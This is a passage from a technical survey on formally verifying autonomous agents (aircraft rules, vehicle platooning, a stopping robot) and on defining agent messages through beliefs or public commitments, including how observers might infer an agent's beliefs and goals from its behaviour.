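A human pilot has to know the Rules of the Air, so a regulator may want evidence that a program in the pilot's place obeys them too. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three of the rules. An aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. They used SPIN to check a simple model, then AJPF to check a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans.

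If another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, the rules about turning contradict each other. In their SPIN version, the researchers added an exception to the formula for left turns so that the formula doesn't apply while something is approaching. A pilot would surely do the same, but the exception came from the researchers, not from the model checker. They also found that many rules have an unstated condition, "unless this would be dangerous", which they wanted to express through the agent's beliefs.

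*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a later study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, lists 23 properties. Fifteen of them describe good airmanship and come from interviews with experts. The program failed to meet one of the formal requirements. The researchers traced the error and corrected the program, which then passed the check. This is the clearest case in this group of studies of a model checker finding a fault in an agent's decisions.

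For most properties, Webster and colleagues used a model of the environment that only determines what the sensors may report, for example that an aircraft is approaching, which they may report at any time. This model contains no distances, so it can't be used to check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet away from others. For that rule they built a more detailed model with distance and time, and verified that the agent keeps its distance from an intruder. The 500-foot figure comes from a rule about low flying, and they assumed that it is a safe separation throughout the flight. This result covers more of the physical world than the others do, and it also depends on more assumptions about it.

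### Joining a convoy

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically, about five metres apart. To join, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader has another vehicle make room and then sends an agreement. The joining vehicle's driver then changes lane by hand, and the automatic speed and steering controllers take over.

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) wrote the vehicles' decision-making code in Gwendolen. They used AJPF to check, among other things, that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. The verification took around 12 hours. The same code controls the vehicle in their simulator and the physical vehicle they were developing.

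The property about changing lane appears in two forms. In the strong form, the vehicle doesn't change lane before it believes there is an agreement. In the weaker form, a vehicle that *never* comes to believe this never changes lane. Checking the weaker form can reveal the same mistake as checking the strong one if AJPF explores every possible sequence of messages. Suppose a vehicle changes lane at once and gets the agreement later. That run satisfies the weaker form, but AJPF also explores a run that starts in the same way and in which the agreement never arrives. This second run violates the weaker form, provided the vehicle keeps its goal of joining.

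The 12 hours are mostly due to the number of perception sequences such an environment allows. If six things may each be perceived or not in every reasoning cycle, there are 64 combinations per cycle and over a billion sequences in five cycles. AJPF merges many of these when they lead to the same state, but Kamali and colleagues still found it infeasible to check the whole platoon this way.

The proof holds whatever the sensors report, even if the reports are false. A vehicle with a broken lane sensor may switch on its speed controller in the wrong lane, but only if it believes that it has changed lane. The proof shows that the program decides correctly given its beliefs, not that those beliefs are true.

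An environment that may report anything also produces false alarms, since it includes combinations that could not occur on any road. It also makes most claims about what eventually happens false, because a vehicle that asks to join may never get an agreement. Kamali and colleagues therefore made the agreement a condition of the property: if a vehicle asks to join and eventually gets an agreement, it eventually starts to change lane.

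A restricted environment takes less computation to check, but it can hide errors. If the rover's designer wrote a Java environment that places obstacles only before the rover sets off, AJPF would never explore the run in the table above and would report that the original property holds.

To verify the whole platoon, Kamali and colleagues replaced each agent with a simple automaton that has clocks but no beliefs, and checked the result with Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems. For a leader and three followers, each check took less than three seconds. Uppaal confirmed that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle that had to make room has done so. This shows that the leader's message is true when it arrives, but it doesn't show anything about the leader's beliefs. AJPF had shown that the follower waits until it believes it has this message. Together, the results imply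 that no vehicle starts to change lane without room, as long as a vehicle believes it has received an agreement only when it has.

The researchers built the Uppaal automata by hand. To connect them with the program, they derived formulas from the automata and verified these formulas on the agent's code.

None of the published properties tests whether a message is sincere, but the language they are written in would allow it, because it has an operator for actions that an agent intends to do, including sending. For example, a follower that has joined reports this to the leader. One could require that whenever the follower intends to send this report, it believes that it has changed lane and that both controllers are on. The plan for sending the report already has these beliefs among its conditions, so the check would probably succeed, although a belief may change after the agent has selected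 the plan.

The verified program also lacks two procedures that a real platoon needs. One keeps the platoon safe when messages are late, and the other dissolves it when the delay is too long to recover from. AJPF failed to verify any property when these procedures were added to the program. A follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), added reasoning about the space a vehicle needs and the space it claims before changing lane.

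### A robot that believes it has stopped

A recent application has a much smaller agent. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, worked with a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Standard navigation software, which nobody has verified, steers the robot from point to point. A separate Gwendolen agent watches the laser scanner and has this one plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
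```

When the scanner reports something within five centimetres, the agent acquires the belief too_close, sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped". A further program then replaces every command from the navigation software with a speed of zero. Benjumea and colleagues modelled this program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that a stop signal always wins. They used AJPF to verify the agent against this property:

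```
□( B(agilex_agent, too_close) → ◊ B(agilex_agent, stopped) )
```

The original requirement is that the robot must stop *immediately*. AJPF can't express time limits, so this became "eventually", which Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation.

The meaning of "stopped" worries me less than it would if nobody had tested the robot, but it isn't what a reader would expect.

The plan adds this belief right after sending the signal, without checking a sensor. If the brakes failed, the agent would still believe that the robot had stopped, and the property would still be true. This is a small version of the problem with the seller that asserts an entry just before sending it.

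The environment printed for the check also has a gap. In each cycle it decides at random whether the agent perceives "stopped", but it never generates "too_close". Unless code that isn't shown generates that percept, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property holds only because its condition never arises. One way to test for this is to ask AJPF to prove that the agent *never* believes too_close; if that proof succeeds, the original property holds vacuously.

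The tests are better evidence that the robot really stops. Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into its path in a laboratory, and it stopped every time. They also point out that stopping isn't always safe, for example if the robot stops next to a hazard.

### Agents with learned parts

In *Safe-ROS*, the verified agent supervises software that may behave unpredictably. Many newer systems put machine learning inside the BDI agent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys these systems and sorts them by whether the learned model serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. How much AJPF can still prove depends largely on which of these the model serves.

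Learned perception causes the least trouble. Suppose a neural network looks at the rover's camera images and reports "obstacle" or nothing. If AJPF has explored every sequence of reports, the proof covers any such network, however often it is wrong, because a mistake only changes which run takes place and the property holds on all runs. If the designer used a restricted environment, the network may produce a sequence outside it, such as one in which an obstacle appears and disappears from one cycle to the next, and the proof does not cover that run.

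In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend using a BDI agent for executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, and confining learning to narrower functions, such as classifying images. They had not yet implemented this proposed design.

A learned model might also choose among the agent's plans. The AIL gathers the plans whose conditions hold and passes them to a selection function, which by default takes the first. A proof about the default function doesn't carry over to a neural network that replaces it, but the designer can have AJPF try every available plan at each choice. Anything AJPF then proves holds for whatever the network selects, because the network can only select plans whose conditions hold. This gives AJPF many more runs to check, and it may no longer be able to prove claims about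 what eventually happens, since a bad network could keep choosing plans that make no progress.

If the model writes new plans while the agent is running, AJPF has no fixed program to explore in advance. The designer can still verify a separate supervisor, like the one in *Safe-ROS*, but the supervisor guarantees only what somebody has written into it.

Agiollo and Omicini also include agents built on large language models that store their knowledge as text, and they treat this text as the agent's belief base. AJPF lets each agent programming language supply its own procedure for determining what an agent believes, so one could in principle connect such an agent to it. The procedure would have to determine whether "there is an obstacle" follows from several paragraphs of English. If it used another language model to do this, "the agent believes there is an obstacle" would mean that the second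 model had output "yes".

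## Does defining messages by public commitments remove the problem?

Program model checkers such as AJPF need the agent's code, which a shop's customers don't have. A customer who has paid for a lens may not care what the seller believes anyway, as long as the lens arrives. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh therefore defined messages by the social commitments they create, which are obligations of one agent to another that both can track. His model is the auction room, where raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid.

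### What a commitment contains

Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, write a commitment with four parts: the debtor, who owes something; the creditor, to whom the debtor owes it; the context, which is the group or institution whose rules apply; and the condition that the debtor has promised to make true. Later work usually splits the condition in two. In the version that Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, use, the debtor promises a result if something else happens first. Leaving out the context, the seller's offer of a lens creates this commitment:

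```
C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered)
```

The seller owes nothing yet. If the buyer pays, the commitment becomes unconditional, which the literature calls "detaching" it. The other steps in the table come from Venkatraman and Singh.

| Step | Who takes it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| create | the debtor, usually with a message to the creditor | the seller offers the lens |
| detach | whoever makes the first condition true | the buyer pays |
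| discharge | the debtor | the seller delivers the lens |
| cancel | the debtor | the seller calls off the sale |
| release | the creditor or the context | the buyer no longer wants the lens |
| delegate | the debtor or the context | a wholesaler takes over the delivery |
| assign | the creditor or the context | the buyer passes the order on to a friend |

If a seller could cancel its commitments whenever it liked, it would never break one. Metacommitments, or commitments about other commitments, restrict cancellation. For example, a marketplace's rules might require a seller who cancels a paid order to refund the buyer. Delegation needs rules too. In Venkatraman and Singh's message pattern, the old debtor tells the creditor and the new debtor about the transfer, but neither has to agree, so without a further rule a seller could hand all its deliveries to a wholesaler that has no lenses.

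### A purchase without a delivery

Suppose the seller offers the lens for $200 and promises delivery within five days of payment. The log then continues as follows:

| Day | Message or event | What the seller owes | What the buyer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the seller makes the offer | delivery, if the buyer pays | nothing |
| 2 | the buyer accepts and promises to pay by day 4 | delivery, if the buyer pays | $200 by day 4 |
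| 3 | the bank records the payment | delivery by day 8 | nothing |
| 8, midnight | the courier has recorded no delivery | delivery, now overdue | nothing |

The payment discharges the buyer's commitment and detaches the seller's. At midnight on day 8 the seller is in violation, and anyone with this log can work that out without seeing either program. The seller is in violation even if it intended to deliver all along and lost the order through a bug.

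If the buyer's acceptance had promised payment *once the lens arrives*, each party's commitment would depend on the other acting first. Both could then wait forever without owing anything, and the log would show no violation.

Without the deadline, the seller would only have to deliver the lens eventually. Even after ten years, a delivery could still be added to the log, so no finite log can show that the seller has broken this promise. With the deadline, the log up to day 8 is enough to show whether the seller broke the promise, because any later delivery would be late.

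Venkatraman and Singh use "eventually" in their own example but avoid this problem because they evaluate a recorded run, whose end in effect serves as the deadline. The computer scientist Pınar Yolum uses a similar test in her contribution to Chopra and colleagues, where agents comply if they have no open commitments. That works for a finished conversation, but on day 5 of this purchase the seller has an open commitment and has done nothing wrong.

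The last two rows of the log also depend on reports from a bank and a courier. If the seller reported the delivery instead, it could lie about that too. Venkatraman and Singh treat deliveries and payments as messages and assume, for simplicity, that a debtor sends a discharge message only when the condition is true. But a dishonest seller has most reason to lie in that message. A marketplace can avoid this assumption by accepting only a courier's record or the buyer's signature as proof of delivery, although it then has to trust the courier or the buyer.

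### Visible to whom?

An agent on a network normally sees only the messages it sends or receives, so a "public" commitment is not necessarily visible to everyone. Venkatraman and Singh designed their message patterns so that a creditor always sees both the message that creates a commitment and the one that resolves it. The creditor may still lack information about other agents' commitments that affect its own.

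Their main example is a fish market. The auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish and promises to sell at that price if exactly one bidder says yes. If two say yes, the promise no longer binds the auctioneer, who may raise the price. A bidder who says yes and gets no fish therefore can't tell whether the auctioneer has cheated or somebody else has also bid. The bidders can find out by pooling their records. In a real fish market, the bidders shout, so each would have heard the other bids.

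The order of messages can also be hard to establish, because two computers' clocks may disagree. Venkatraman and Singh use vector clocks. Each agent counts its own steps and attaches to every message a list of the latest counts it has for all the agents. One message comes after another if none of its counts is lower and at least one is higher. In their example run, one bidder's "no" carries the list [1,2,0] and the other's carries [2,0,2]. Neither is later than the other by this rule, so the record doesn't show which came first. The auctioneer's next price carries [5,2,2], which is later than both, so the auctioneer had received both refusals before it lowered the price.

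Suppose our seller withdraws its offer just as the buyer pays. The vector clocks, with the seller's count first, are [1,0] for the offer, [2,0] for the withdrawal and [1,2] for the payment, so the payment and the withdrawal are unordered. The buyer will conclude that the seller owes a lens, and the seller will conclude that it doesn't. In his group's statement, Amit Chopra describes this kind of disagreement as a central difficulty for asynchronous systems. The vector clocks reveal the conflict but don't settle it, so the protocol needs a rule, such as counting a withdrawal only once the buyer has received it.

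All of this assumes that nobody forges timestamps and that the network delivers every message. Venkatraman and Singh state both assumptions and suggest that an institution could ask for certified logs before penalising anyone.

### Committing to be sincere

A promise fits this scheme easily, but most of the difficulties with FIPA's standard concern "inform". Singh took his treatment of assertions from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a speaker always makes three claims: that the content is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in saying it. Singh turned each claim into a commitment. Here x is the sender, y the receiver and p the content:

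| Claim | inform | promise |
|---|---|---|
| objective | to y: p is true | to y: p will come true |
| subjective | to y: x believes p | to y: x intends that p will come true |
| practical | to the group: x has reason to know p | to the group: x can make p happen |

FIPA's sincerity condition therefore remains in the second row, but the sender vouches that it is met, and meeting it is no longer required to send the message properly. A sender that lies still performs a valid "inform" but breaks a commitment by doing so.

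The objective commitment and FIPA's sincerity condition catch different sellers. In each row below, the seller says that the lens is in stock.

| Lens on the shelf? | Seller believes it is there? | Sincerity condition | Objective commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | met | kept |
| no | yes | met | broken |
| yes | no | violated | kept |
| no | no | violated | broken |

The objective commitment is much easier to check, because a visit to the shelf settles the last column. But this check can't distinguish the honest mistake in the second row from the lie in the fourth. It also misses the would-be liar in the third row, whose record was wrong and who told the truth by accident. A buyer who wants the lens has no complaint in that case, though it might hesitate to order from that seller again.

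To check the subjective commitment, an outsider would have to infer the sender's beliefs from its other messages and actions, which Singh considers unreliable without strong assumptions about how the agent works. He concludes that the subjective commitment "cannot be used" in open systems, where different parties supply the agents.

He does mention contradictory statements as possible evidence. Suppose the seller tells one buyer that the last lens is in stock and, at the same moment, tells another that it is gone. If the seller's beliefs are consistent, at least one message is insincere. But at least one is also false, so the seller has broken an objective commitment, and the observer can establish that without a theory of the seller's beliefs.

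The practical commitment falls between truth and sincerity. Singh's formula for "inform" requires, roughly, that the content be true in every situation similar to one in which the sender would say it. If "similar" means "looks the same to the sender", this comes close to Wooldridge's rule that senders must know what they assert. The seller with the slow clerk would then break this commitment too. The group can investigate the breach by asking how often the shop counts its stock, which is easier than finding out what its program believes.

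Singh's table oddly makes the *receiver* of a request the debtor, meaning the party that is committed, so anyone could commit the shop to supplying a lens by asking for one. But in his explanation, Singh says only that the sender expects the receiver to commit itself. The table would be right in a marketplace where shops have agreed in advance to honour requests. Elsewhere, a request should create no commitment until the shop accepts it.

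### Taking sincerity out of the definition

Others, such as Pitt and Mamdani in their protocol-based semantics, kept mental states but gave them a smaller role. *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication* similarly proposes that sincerity should be a guideline for cooperating agents, not part of the binding standard.

The simplest protocol lists which messages may follow which. After an offer, for example, the buyer may accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. An observer can check a log against this list without inferring what the agents believe or intend. But Singh objects that such a list gives the messages no meaning, and that arbitrary tokens would work just as well. A seller that offers a lens, receives the money and then sends a polite closing message may have followed every rule about sequence but still owe the buyer the lens.

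Fixed sequences can also be too strict. A buyer that pays without first sending an acceptance would violate a protocol that requires one. Under the commitment definition, the payment detaches the seller's commitment, and the sale can go ahead. Singh keeps some rules about order. A bid that arrives before anyone has announced what is for sale doesn't commit the bidder to anything definite.

Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, in *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, stayed closer to FIPA. They wrote that the criticisms of its semantics, including that it can't be verified, "can be contested", though they didn't argue the point. They dropped the condition that the sender must not believe the receiver already has an opinion. This change would allow the closing message at $5. They also moved sincerity and trust into a separate layer of assumptions, which a designer can relax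 when the agents don't cooperate. With this framework they proved that a version of the Contract Net protocol always terminates.

Their version of "propose" shows how close the two approaches can come. The seller informs the buyer that it will intend to dispatch the lens if it believes the buyer intends it to. The buyer accepts by informing the seller that it does intend this. Paurobally and colleagues call this a conditional "promise" (their quotation marks). If the seller then does nothing, their semantics implies that the seller no longer has the intention or that the proposal was false, but not that the seller owes anyone the lens.

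A third possibility is to record *expressed* beliefs. When the seller sends "inform", the public record gains the entry "the seller has expressed the belief that the lens is in stock", whatever the seller privately believes. Each message changes the record in a fixed way, so an observer can check whether the next message is allowed given the current entries. This approach keeps the vocabulary of belief, which many designers find natural. An observer can also detect a seller that expresses the opposite belief a minute later without withdrawing the earlier one, but not a seller that lies consistently.

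### What code can show and what a log can show

The possible checks depend on how a language defines its messages and on whether the inspector has the agent's program, a record of its behaviour, or only the rules of the protocol.

| The inspector has | Messages defined by belief and intention | Messages defined by commitments |
|---|---|---|
| the program | can try to prove sincerity on all runs, given an agreed rule for beliefs | can try to prove that the agent will keep its commitments on all runs |
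| a log of messages and events | can't settle whether the sender was sincere | can find the violations that have already happened |
| only the protocol's rules | can't judge any particular agent | can check whether the rules allow agents to reach a bad situation |

Even with a commitment-based language, assurance before deployment therefore still requires the agents' code. Venkatraman and Singh acknowledge that checking recorded runs has the same limit as testing. For example, a dishonest shop can deliver a hundred cheap lenses on time and then keep the money for the first expensive one.

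### Commitments in a model checker

*Computational logics and verification techniques of multi-agent commitments*, by El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, distinguishes between checking a protocol at design time, tracking commitments during a run, and identifying which agents complied after the run. For all three, a checker must be able to tell in which states a commitment exists.

Singh's formal model treats commitment much as BDI logics treat intention. A relation picks out a set of possible courses of events for each debtor and creditor, and the debtor is committed to p if p holds on all of them. The question of where this relation comes from is the grounding problem again. The printed definition also has a separate fault. In Singh's table, the content of a promise is that something will happen on the *real* course of events, which is either true on every course the relation picks out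 or false on every one. Taken literally, the definition commits a seller to deliver only if the seller will in fact deliver, or if the relation picks out no courses, in which case the seller is committed to everything. The seller could then break a commitment only if it were also committed to the impossible. Singh plainly meant something else, since he says that agents can make false promises.

Venkatraman and Singh avoid the difficulty by treating a commitment as a basic fact that is true in the states where the commitment exists. Messages create and remove commitments. A model checker can treat each commitment as an ordinary variable, and the designer can't choose its value to suit the result because the protocol specifies which messages change it.

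A small example can be checked by hand. A seller has one lens and two possible buyers. The seller's commitment to each buyer can be absent, conditional, owed or discharged. The seller may make each buyer one offer at any time, a buyer with an offer may pay, the seller may deliver if it still has the lens, and nobody cancels.

Before the lens is delivered, the seller's commitment to each buyer can be absent, conditional or owed, which gives nine states. After the delivery, either commitment can be the discharged one and the other can have any of those three values, which gives six more. In two of the fifteen states, a buyer has paid and is still owed a lens, but the seller has none left. The checker would report a run with two offers, two payments and one delivery that leads to such a state. No message in this run is a lie, and the seller may have intended to keep each promise when making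 it.

If the seller makes an offer only when it has the lens and no other commitment is open, there are seven reachable states, and the seller doesn't owe a lens it lacks in any of them. But a buyer that never answers now blocks the sale to the other buyer, so offers should expire.

Venkatraman and Singh run their checker on recorded messages instead. Each message is a state, and vector clocks supply the order. This order is only partial, and there may be too many possible complete orders to check. For example, if ten buyers each exchange four messages with a shop, and the conversations are independent, the forty messages could have occurred in about 10^34 orders. They prove that, for protocols built from their message patterns, the checker can get the same answer by working directly on the partial order, which would require only forty states in this example.

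### Why anyone would still want beliefs

The main complaint about commitments is that they don't explain what an agent will do. Frank Dignum argues in Chopra and colleagues that replacing beliefs with commitments only moves the problem, because nothing in the definition connects a commitment to the debtor's behaviour. The buyer knows that the seller owes a lens, but not whether the seller will deliver it. Knowing the seller's intentions would help the buyer predict this, as would knowing that the seller fears losing its licence. Dignum therefore wants institutions that react when an agent breaks a commitment.

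Chopra replies that commitments were never meant to predict behaviour. They define what others may expect of an agent, and whether it meets those expectations is up to its designer. This seems right for a standard, but it leaves the designer with most of the work, since a program still has to decide whether to make an offer at all. With FIPA's definitions, a planner like Artimis could choose a message for its effect on the hearer's beliefs. Jamal Bentahar accepts public definitions but thinks that beliefs and intentions still have an important role in such decisions.

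The concept of deception is harder to give up. A liar, in the ordinary sense, says something it believes to be false, and a public record can't show what it believed. A court that punishes fraud more severely than carelessness has to consider what the speaker believed, and so does a marketplace deciding whether to ban a seller or give it better inventory software.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis nevertheless use deception as an argument against mental definitions. They point out that intention-based languages were apparently designed for cooperation, whereas a language for commerce has to work when agents deceive each other. They also cite two biologists, Searcy and Nowicki, who study deceit in animals by asking how a false alarm harms and benefits the animal that gives it, whether or not the animal can form an intention. One could study shops the same way, by asking whether a seller's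 false "in stock" messages tend to bring it deposits. This may be enough to design a fair marketplace, but it would not distinguish intentional deception from a bug in the stock record that produced the same profitable pattern.

Jones and Artikis also doubt that an assertion is a commitment. When a cook says that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes, nobody has taken on an obligation. They think an assertion ought to be true in the same sense, meaning that what people assert is true when the practice of asserting works properly. Singh answers that there are two kinds of commitment, practical ones to do something and "dialectical" ones, in which a speaker stands behind a claim. The difference affects the buyer's remedies. The buyer can demand that a seller deliver a promised lens. If the seller falsely says that a lens is in stock, the buyer can demand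 a correction and perhaps compensation, but the seller can't make the original statement true.

### Agreement among researchers, and practice

Despite these disputes, the nine contributors to Chopra and colleagues' paper agreed that social concepts must underlie the meaning of messages in open systems, that FIPA's semantics isn't suitable for specifying protocols in those systems, and that commitment is an important concept for formalising communication. Several of the nine had spent years developing commitment-based languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey of the whole field would be. Still, the agreement included Jones and Artikis, who doubted that commitment is central.

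According to Jones and Artikis, FIPA itself asked for approaches based on publicly accessible factors instead of the mental states of individual agents in about 2001 or 2002, before its standard was final. Jones and Marco Colombetti both responded, and some important people at FIPA were enthusiastic, but the organisation didn't follow up and kept the mental definitions.

In the same statement, Singh gives up on having a single set of message types for everybody. A price quote may report the last price at which something traded, as on a stock exchange, or it may be a firm offer, as in most shops. If the seller sends "the lens costs $200" and the buyer pays, whether the seller owes a lens depends on which convention applies. Singh wants each community of users to choose its convention and publish it. This resembles the earlier suggestion that each designer publish a rule for its program's beliefs,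 but here the two sides agree on the rule before anyone has an interest in a particular verdict.

Software has mostly used the message types without either kind of meaning. Chopra and colleagues note that JADE, a widely known Java framework for agents, provides FIPA's message types but doesn't implement their semantics. Little software supported commitments at the time either, although researchers had used them to model car insurance claims and foreign exchange transactions.

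Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025 for agents from different vendors, organises communication around tasks. An agent that takes on a task reports its state, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". The protocol doesn't define these reports in terms of the agent's beliefs, intentions or commitments. If a seller agent reports that the task "send the lens" is completed, anyone with the log can check that the protocol permitted the report at that point. But the two companies have to settle in their own contract whether "completed" means that the courier has the lens, and what the seller owes if the courier doesn't.

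## Can beliefs and intentions be inferred from a record of behaviour?

A marketplace's log can show that a seller broke a commitment to deliver a lens, but not whether the seller was lying or mistaken when it said that the lens was in stock. An operator who wants to ban liars and help careless sellers needs to know which it was. If the sellers keep their code secret, the operator can only infer this from their behaviour. People routinely judge each other's beliefs and intentions this way, and Dennett's intentional stance applies the same approach to machines. Several groups of researchers have developed methods for calculating such judgements. Each method needs an assumption that the record can't supply, and the answer often changes with the assumption.

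### One record, two greenhouses

Suppose two greenhouses run the same program, which closes the roof whenever its moisture gauge is wet. Only rain can wet the gauge in the first greenhouse, but in the second a neighbour's sprinkler sometimes reaches it too.

| Run | Weather | Gauge | Roof | First greenhouse | Second greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | wet | closes | possible | possible |
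| 2 | dry | dry | stays open | possible | possible |
| 3 | dry, sprinkler on | wet | closes | impossible | possible |

An observer records run 1 in each greenhouse. If a program knows something when it is true in every state where the program's local state is the same, the program in the first greenhouse knows that it is raining, since the gauge there is wet only in run 1. The program in the second greenhouse doesn't know this, because its local state is the same in run 3, when it isn't raining. Yet the two programs, their memory contents and the two records are identical.

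A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because every run of the first greenhouse is also a run of the second. A thousand days without the sprinkler fit both. A record can refute a claim to knowledge, though. One recorded instance of run 3, together with run 1, shows that a wet gauge isn't enough for the program to know whether it is raining. The observer has to see the gauge to conclude this, because someone who sees only the roof can't rule out that the program uses a second sensor to distinguish rain from sprinklers but closes the roof for both.

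### Taking an umbrella

Belief doesn't depend on what is actually possible, so an observer might hope to work out an agent's beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain, multiplied by the harm from getting wet, exceeds the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella.

| | Chance of rain, in the agent's view | Loss from getting wet | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
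| First agent | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Second agent | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

One agent expects rain but doesn't much mind getting wet, while another thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Both take an umbrella whenever the inconvenience of carrying it is below 1.2 units. An observer who saw their choices at every level of inconvenience could infer the product of how likely each agent thinks rain is and how much it dislikes getting wet, but could not infer either factor separately.

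An observer could tell the two agents apart with a bet, by offering each a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if it rains. The ticket is worth 0.6 to the first agent, who buys it, and 0.2 to the second, who doesn't. By varying the price, the observer can find the probability each agent assigns to rain and then calculate the loss.

This only works if the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains. Suppose the second agent values money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because it can then pay for a taxi. The ticket is now worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to it, and the two agents again make the same choices at every price.

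The same trade-off can hide a lie. Suppose a seller gains some amount from every sale but pays a penalty if the lens is gone. It says "in stock" whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance it gives to the lens being gone. One seller thinks this chance is 0.1 and faces a penalty of 45. Another thinks it is 0.9 and faces a penalty of 5. The expected penalty is 4.5 for both, so they make the claim in the same sales, although the second is almost sure that it's false.

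If both sellers' estimates are accurate, the second will fail to deliver nine times as often as the first, and the difference will be visible in the log. But an observer who infers a seller's beliefs from its failures is assuming that those beliefs are accurate. Under that assumption, the observer cannot distinguish a liar from a seller that is confident because its stock record is badly wrong.

### Ascribing beliefs when the goals are known

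An observer can break the tie by fixing the agent's goals in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz do this in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, which turns McCarthy's idea of ascribing mental qualities into a procedure. They represent an agent's belief without probabilities, as the set of worlds it treats as plausible among those its knowledge leaves open. For each course of action, the agent lists the outcomes in the plausible worlds, then uses a decision criterion to select the best list. The observer takes the goals and the criterion as given and looks for a set of plausible worlds that would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

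In one example, a robot has to find a can that is at A, B or C, and it can recognise the can from two metres away. The value of a search is 30 minus the distance travelled in metres. A is about 11 metres from the start and B is about 4 metres from A, so going to A and then to B is worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The observer sees the robot set off on a path towards A and B. If the robot thought that only one place was plausible, it would go straight there, and if it thought that all three were, it would stay closer to the middle. The observer therefore ascribes to the robot the belief that the can is at A or B, and predicts that it will keep going until it can see which, then turn towards the can.

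The result depends on the decision criterion as well as the goals. Suppose carrying an umbrella reduces an agent's utility by 2 and getting wet reduces it by 3. One agent picks the action with the best worst case (maximin), and another picks the one with the best average.

| Weather the agent finds plausible | Best worst case | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| rain only | takes the umbrella | takes the umbrella |
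| dry only | leaves it | leaves it |
| rain or dry | takes it | leaves it |

If the observer assumes the first criterion, an agent that leaves its umbrella at home must believe that it will stay dry, but under the second it may have no opinion about the weather.

Even with a fixed criterion, several beliefs may fit an agent's behaviour. An agent that takes its umbrella under the first criterion may expect rain or have no opinion. Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm returns the belief that makes the fewest assumptions, which here is no opinion. This is a cautious choice for predicting behaviour but a strange one for judging sincerity. If the agent also announced that it was going to rain, the algorithm's choice would make the agent insincere, even though expecting rain would explain its behaviour equally well and make it sincere.

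Some behaviour fits no belief. For example, carrying a broken umbrella burdens an agent without helping it in any weather. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) characterised a class of "goal-seeking" agents to which an observer can always ascribe beliefs. They also proposed two criteria for choosing between models that fit equally well, and gave conditions under which the choice is unique.

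Prediction also requires an assumption about how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that when an agent gets new information, it continues to find the same possibilities plausible, except those the information rules out. They prove that this assumption is barely restrictive for a broad class of agents that remember their whole history. If an observer can ascribe beliefs to such an agent at the start, and again whenever something happens that the agent had thought implausible, the observer can ascribe beliefs that change in this way.

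The assumption about goals is harder to accept. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend it by saying that machines are agents of their designers and usually have a purpose. That seems fair for a robot sent to find a can. But a seller's purpose is part of what the marketplace's auditor is trying to find out. An auditor who assumes that the seller wants to serve its customers honestly will take "in stock" to mean that the seller believes the lens is there, even when the seller is lying.

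### Inferring goals from the cost of plans

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fix the beliefs and infer the goal. The observer has a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each and a model of what every action does and costs. For each goal G, a planning program calculates the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference determines how well the goal explains the observations:

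```
Δ(G, O)              =  cost(G, O) − cost(G, not O)
P(O|G) / P(not O|G)  =  exp(−β Δ(G, O))
P(G|O)               =  α P(O|G) P(G)
```

The constant β expresses how reliably the agent prefers cheap plans, and α makes the probabilities of the goals add up to 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot can move one square forward, backward, left or right, each at a cost of 1. Shelf M is straight ahead, while L and R are ahead to the left and right. At first, all three are equally likely to be the robot's destination, and β is 1. The robot's first move is forward.

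| Goal | Extra cost of not moving forward first | Δ | P(O\|G) | P(G\|O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| M | 2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The move is part of a shortest plan for every shelf, but only a robot going to M would need extra steps if it started differently. M therefore becomes the most likely goal. Even if β were very large, so that the robot almost never wasted a step, the probability of M would rise only to 0.5.

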